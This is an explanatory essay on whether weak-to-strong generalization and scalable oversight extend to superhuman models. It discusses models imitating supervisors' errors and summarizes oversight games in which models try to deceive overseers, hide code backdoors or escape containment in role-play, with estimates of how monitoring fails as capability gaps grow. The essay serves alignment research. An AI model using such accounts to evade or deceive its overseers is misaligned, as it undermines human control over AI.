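All the experiments so far had answer keys, which people supervising a superhuman model would lack. People may soon be in that position. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI is surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. The implications for superhuman students depend on whether the experimental trends continue beyond the pairs of models researchers have tested.

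### What an extrapolation needs

Extrapolating the trends to superhuman students requires a measure of the capability gap that applies to both people and models. Pretraining compute and parameter counts apply only to models. Test scores can be used for both, but only on tasks with an answer key, and they stop measuring differences in capability near the maximum score. If people score 95% and two models score 99% and 100%, it is hard to tell from the scores how much better the second model is than the first.

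Ratings from head-to-head contests, such as Elo in chess, have no upper limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. A person could in principle earn a rating there too. But because people cast the votes, a model's rating doesn't rise with improvements that voters can't recognise, and those improvements matter most here.

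A person and a small model with the same score or rating may also make quite different mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors.

The trend also has to stay stable beyond the measured range. In the experiments, its direction changed with the task, the method and the number of weak labels. Even a single clean series of measurements leaves a lot open. Suppose someone measures PGR at gaps of one to four orders of magnitude in compute, about the range that open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters cover by EleutherAI's rule. Let g be the gap, and compare two curves:

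logarithmic: PGR = 0.31 + 0.30 · log₁₀(g)

quadratic: PGR = 0.16 + 0.16 · g − 0.02 · g²

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Measured PGR | Logarithmic curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 5 | | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 7 | | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 8 | | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The two curves differ by about 0.01 at the measured points, far less than the usual noise in PGR. Four orders of magnitude further on, a student with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 95% would reach 80% on the first curve, recovering most of the performance gap, but only 66% on the second, recovering very little. A laboratory with a longer series of models could tell which curve is right at a capability gap of seven orders of magnitude, but it would face the same ambiguity beyond its own largest gap.

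The numbers are invented, but both shapes are plausible. PGR could keep rising if larger students know more and need less help from the labels, or start falling if they eventually learn to copy their supervisors.

Finally, an extrapolation requires a strong ceiling. If nobody can produce correct labels, nobody can measure that ceiling or score the student or the supervisor. A developer could see how often the student disagreed with its supervisors but not whether it was correcting their mistakes or making its own. In Li and Cai's example, the same predictions are compatible with both, so better statistics on unlabelled data wouldn't solve this in general.

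People can check some answers that they couldn't have produced, such as a program that passes a thorough set of tests. But where a reliable check exists, developers can train on its results and need weak labels less. Recovery on such tasks may be a poor guide to recovery on tasks that have no check.

Researchers can measure a real ceiling by using supervisors who know less than the best available experts. In "sandwiching", non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can mark. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) recommends tasks of this kind, and research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. These tests replace the small model with a person, which removes one weakness of the analogy, but they still can't show what happens when the student is better than the experts.

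### Two ways in which the experiments are too easy

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. Both probably make the measured PGR too high.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text. A model finetuned on human judgments could then learn to output the judgment a person would give, errors included, instead of its own best answer. Earlier theoretical work called such a model a "human simulator". The students in the OpenAI experiments had no comparable training in what a small language model would say, so their supervisors' errors may have been unusually hard to copy.

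Using human supervisors instead of small models could change the slope of the trend as well as its height. Larger students copied fewer errors from small models, which helped PGR rise on the language benchmarks. If larger models get better at predicting human errors, PGR under human supervisors could rise more slowly with student size, or could fall.

The team tested this by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt, and average PGR dropped to almost nothing. The result shows how much of the gain can be lost, but not how close real human supervision comes to that extreme. The later experiments on distillation in pretraining test it indirectly. Students lost their advantage once they had enough data to reproduce their teachers, but those teachers were also models, not humans.

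The other difference is that the students had probably seen much of the task material in pretraining. People discuss science questions and moral dilemmas online, so the pretraining data contained human-level answers that the weak labels could elicit. No such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. A model would have to acquire those another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and Burns and colleagues expect knowledge learned that way to be harder to elicit.

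Larger models retain more of their training data, so this leakage probably makes the language trend steeper. The AlexNet experiment avoids the problem, and its students still recovered about half of the gap. That is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge that was not written down in a model's training data, but it is not good evidence that recovery rises with the student's ability.

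Later results also suggest that leakage isn't the whole explanation. On Wen and colleagues' mathematics test, which models couldn't solve by recalling answers, the best new method recovered nearly all of the gap. Those students had still been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so the tests exclude leakage through recall of particular questions but not through general familiarity with the subject.

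### Would a strong enough student copy everything?

A November 2025 post on GreaterWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, generalizes the imitation problem with a Bayesian argument. A sufficiently strong student can represent its supervisor exactly, including its errors. The supervisor's rule then predicts the weak labels better than the truth does, so the student should converge on that rule given enough labels. If so, weak-to-strong generalization must fail once the capability gap is large enough.

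Suppose a student assigns probability to only two explanations of its labels. In the first, the labels are correct except for random errors 20% of the time. In the second, they follow the supervisor's actual rule, which predicts every label. Each correct label favours the second explanation by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each wrong label favours it by 1/0.2 = 5. Ten labels, two of them wrong, favour it by about 1.25⁸ × 5² = 149. At this error rate, a student that began at a million to one in favour of the first explanation would favour the second after about 28 labels, and one that began at a trillion to one would need only twice as many.

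Real students train on thousands of weak labels and still beat their supervisors, so they evidently can't find the supervisor's rule so easily. The post explains why even a much larger model might not. Suppose a supervisor is undecided between "the coin always lands heads" and "the coin always lands tails", and labels each flip by sampling from its beliefs. The labels are then a random mixture of heads and tails. A student that has both hypotheses still can't predict those labels well unless it also has a third, that the coin is fair. To imitate a model, a student has to represent the model's uncertainty and mistakes as well as its ideas. The post compares this to emulating an old game console on a modern computer, which takes far more processing power than the console had.

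On this account, how closely a student imitates its supervisor depends on the capability gap between them. A student doesn't copy its supervisor's errors if they are too hard for it to represent. When the gap is wide enough, the student can represent the errors and copies them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) falls.

The evidence from OpenAI's models suggests the opposite, since larger students copied less. On the language tasks, this held for both the percentage of the supervisor's mistakes copied and the loss on those mistakes, so it doesn't depend on rounding the student's probabilities to a yes or no. Burns and colleagues also cite earlier distillation research in which models struggled to fit one another's predictions even when they had the capacity.

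The two are compatible if error-copying falls with student size over the range that OpenAI tested and rises beyond it. To test this, researchers could train students of many sizes on increasing numbers of weak labels and record how many labels it takes before each one starts to repeat the supervisor's errors on new questions. If larger students always need more labels, the limit moves further away as models grow and may never matter in practice. If students beyond some size start to need fewer, the limit is real and researchers can estimate where it lies.

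A student's pretraining data also affects how easily it imitates its supervisor. According to the post, a student could probably imitate GPT-2 more easily if its pretraining data contained a lot of GPT-2's output. Researchers could test this by pretraining two otherwise identical students, one of them partly on the supervisor's text. For human supervisors, they could use questions with both expert answers and non-expert labels to check whether larger students get closer to the expert answers or to the non-experts' mistakes. Having few human labels would delay imitation, but a model's pretraining data already contains far more evidence of how people go wrong than any set of labels does.

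The post also expresses doubt that the mechanism can take students much beyond the human level. If weak labels work by pointing the student to good behaviour that it has already read about, the best behaviour in the pretraining data is roughly the limit. A student could exceed it only through whatever the network's architecture adds. The post describes this as possible, since models do answer questions that nobody has asked before, but as a weaker reason for confidence.

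As a partial remedy, the post proposes treating each weak label as limited evidence and bounding the combined influence of all the labels. Suppose a student gives a supervisor's mistaken rule a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If ten labels each double the odds, the probability rises to 99%. If instead the first label doubles the odds and each later label adds half as much to the log odds as the one before, all the labels together can at most quadruple the odds, and the probability stays below 31%. The same bound limits what the student can learn from correct labels, so someone has to decide in advance how much to trust the supervisor. According to the post, this isn't expected to make superhuman performance any more likely.

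### How oversight scales in four games

A person who supervises a superhuman model may also have to catch it doing something wrong. Engels and colleagues studied this problem by having language models of different strengths play games against each other. One side, the overseer, tries to detect or stop the other, which has instructions to deceive or defeat it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles in each game, and the overseer's chance of winning is

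p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

At equal ratings, the overseer wins half its games. It wins 24% when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

These are ratings for one game, and the researchers wanted to know how they depend on general ability. They expected three phases. A model below some minimum level can't play at all, then its rating rises in a straight line with general ability, and finally it stops rising because the model already plays as well as anyone can. They fitted such lines to as many as 14 models per game and used them to estimate how well an overseer would do against an opponent 400 points stronger on Chatbot Arena:

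| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden killer among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

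Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In Wargames, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones, and the low success rate is probably due more to the game favouring escape than to the gap. Backdoor Code has the most worrying slopes, though stronger models there were better at writing backdoors that worked rather than at hiding them.

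These estimates are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiments was more than 274 points apart. The opponents were ordinary models told to misbehave, and the programs were simpler than real software.

Engels and colleagues then asked when it helps to oversee in steps, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one that becomes the next overseer. In their model, every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. If ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability, a total gap of 400 gives these results:

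| Number of steps | Overseer wins 91% of games against an equal | Overseer wins 50% of games against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |

Small steps help in the first game because each one is fairly safe. In the second, even the smallest step has only about a 50% chance of success, and each added step is another chance to fail. The researchers prove that a single step is best in an even game like this, whatever the gap. In games that strongly favour the overseer, they find that the best number of steps approaches 0.0058 times the gap, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

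This differs from bootstrapping on chess puzzles, where a poor intermediate model passed on some of its errors but didn't make the whole chain fail. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If successive models miss the same things, as the evidence on converging errors suggests they might, an opponent that gets past one overseer is more likely to get past the next.

PGR is the share of a performance gap that a student closes, whereas an overseer's win rate is its chance of stopping an opponent. A student that closes half of the gap on science questions doesn't show whether its supervisor would notice a backdoor. A PGR of 0.1 means that the student is somewhat better than its supervisor, while a win rate of 10% means that the overseer usually fails to stop its opponent. Engels and colleagues also didn't train the stronger model on the overseer's judgments, and they left extending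 their analysis to weak-to-strong training for later work.

The two settings also differ in how the stronger model uses its extra ability. In weak-to-strong training, the student's knowledge helps it give the right answer, so a wider gap can raise PGR. In the games, the opponent uses its knowledge against the overseer, so a wider gap can lower the overseer's win rate. Both could happen with the same two models, so a good PGR is reassuring only if the student is not working against its supervisor.

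### Who expects generalization to be enough?

Burns and colleagues hoped to use weak-to-strong generalization for the crucial step of aligning the first model able to do alignment research, which would then work on aligning stronger models. That first model would probably already be superhuman in some ways. The weak labels would only have to draw out a few kinds of knowledge, such as whether an action is dangerous, a statement is true or code is safe to run. The team didn't think naive finetuning was good enough for this, but thought better methods could be.

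A broader hope doesn't rely on weak labels. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, cite a February 2026 interview with Amodei for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that nobody can check. For example, models already write well, although there is no set of correct answers to check writing against.

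Bowkis and colleagues think this example proves little. People can judge writing fairly reliably even if they can't define what makes it good, so developers can train on those judgments directly. The researchers worry about tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, and argue that alignment research is full of them. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model implies about a much stronger one.

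One plan is for each generation of AI agents to produce the evidence that the next is safe, in steps small enough for the current agents to manage. This plan could fail even if every agent is honest. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for.

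Their other concern is evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each favour "safe" by a factor of two. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the studies would look just as reassuring for an unsafe model. Then the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%.

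One could train agents on a similar task that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that they also become good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody could measure whether it had worked without already being able to judge the new tests. They see two ways forward. One is a theory good enough to predict how training generalizes, so that a prediction could replace the missing ceiling. The other is better methods of checking the hard tasks, which would let researchers measure the ceiling itself.

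Others doubt the timetable more than the method. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that a reliable way to align superintelligence is more than a year or two away, even if AI speeds up the research. OpenAI is cautious about extrapolation itself, and in *How we think about safety and alignment* it describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

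*People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, late November 2026) proposes to restrict the gap directly by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Part of OpenAI's argument, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A second principle would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

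Amodei's proposals mainly concern speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In his November essay, he adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving its successors, partly to give human researchers more time to study it. The wait is also meant to help oversight, but it would not narrow the eventual gap between people and models.

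The weak-to-strong experiments give only mixed support for small steps. Smaller gaps meant better recovery for OpenAI's students in chess but not on language tasks. Engels and colleagues reason that small steps help when an overseer would usually beat an opponent of equal ability, which implies that limiting step size helps more if developers can also make oversight easy at each step. OpenAI's proposal depends less on these trends because it would keep models closer to the range in which people can still check the results.

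Applying the trends to superhuman students requires a way to measure the capability gap between models and people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI post, Downes (2026) notes that the post refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress, and he thinks the proposal amounts to no limit at all. Perplexity can rank models by how well they predict text, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's work a person could check.
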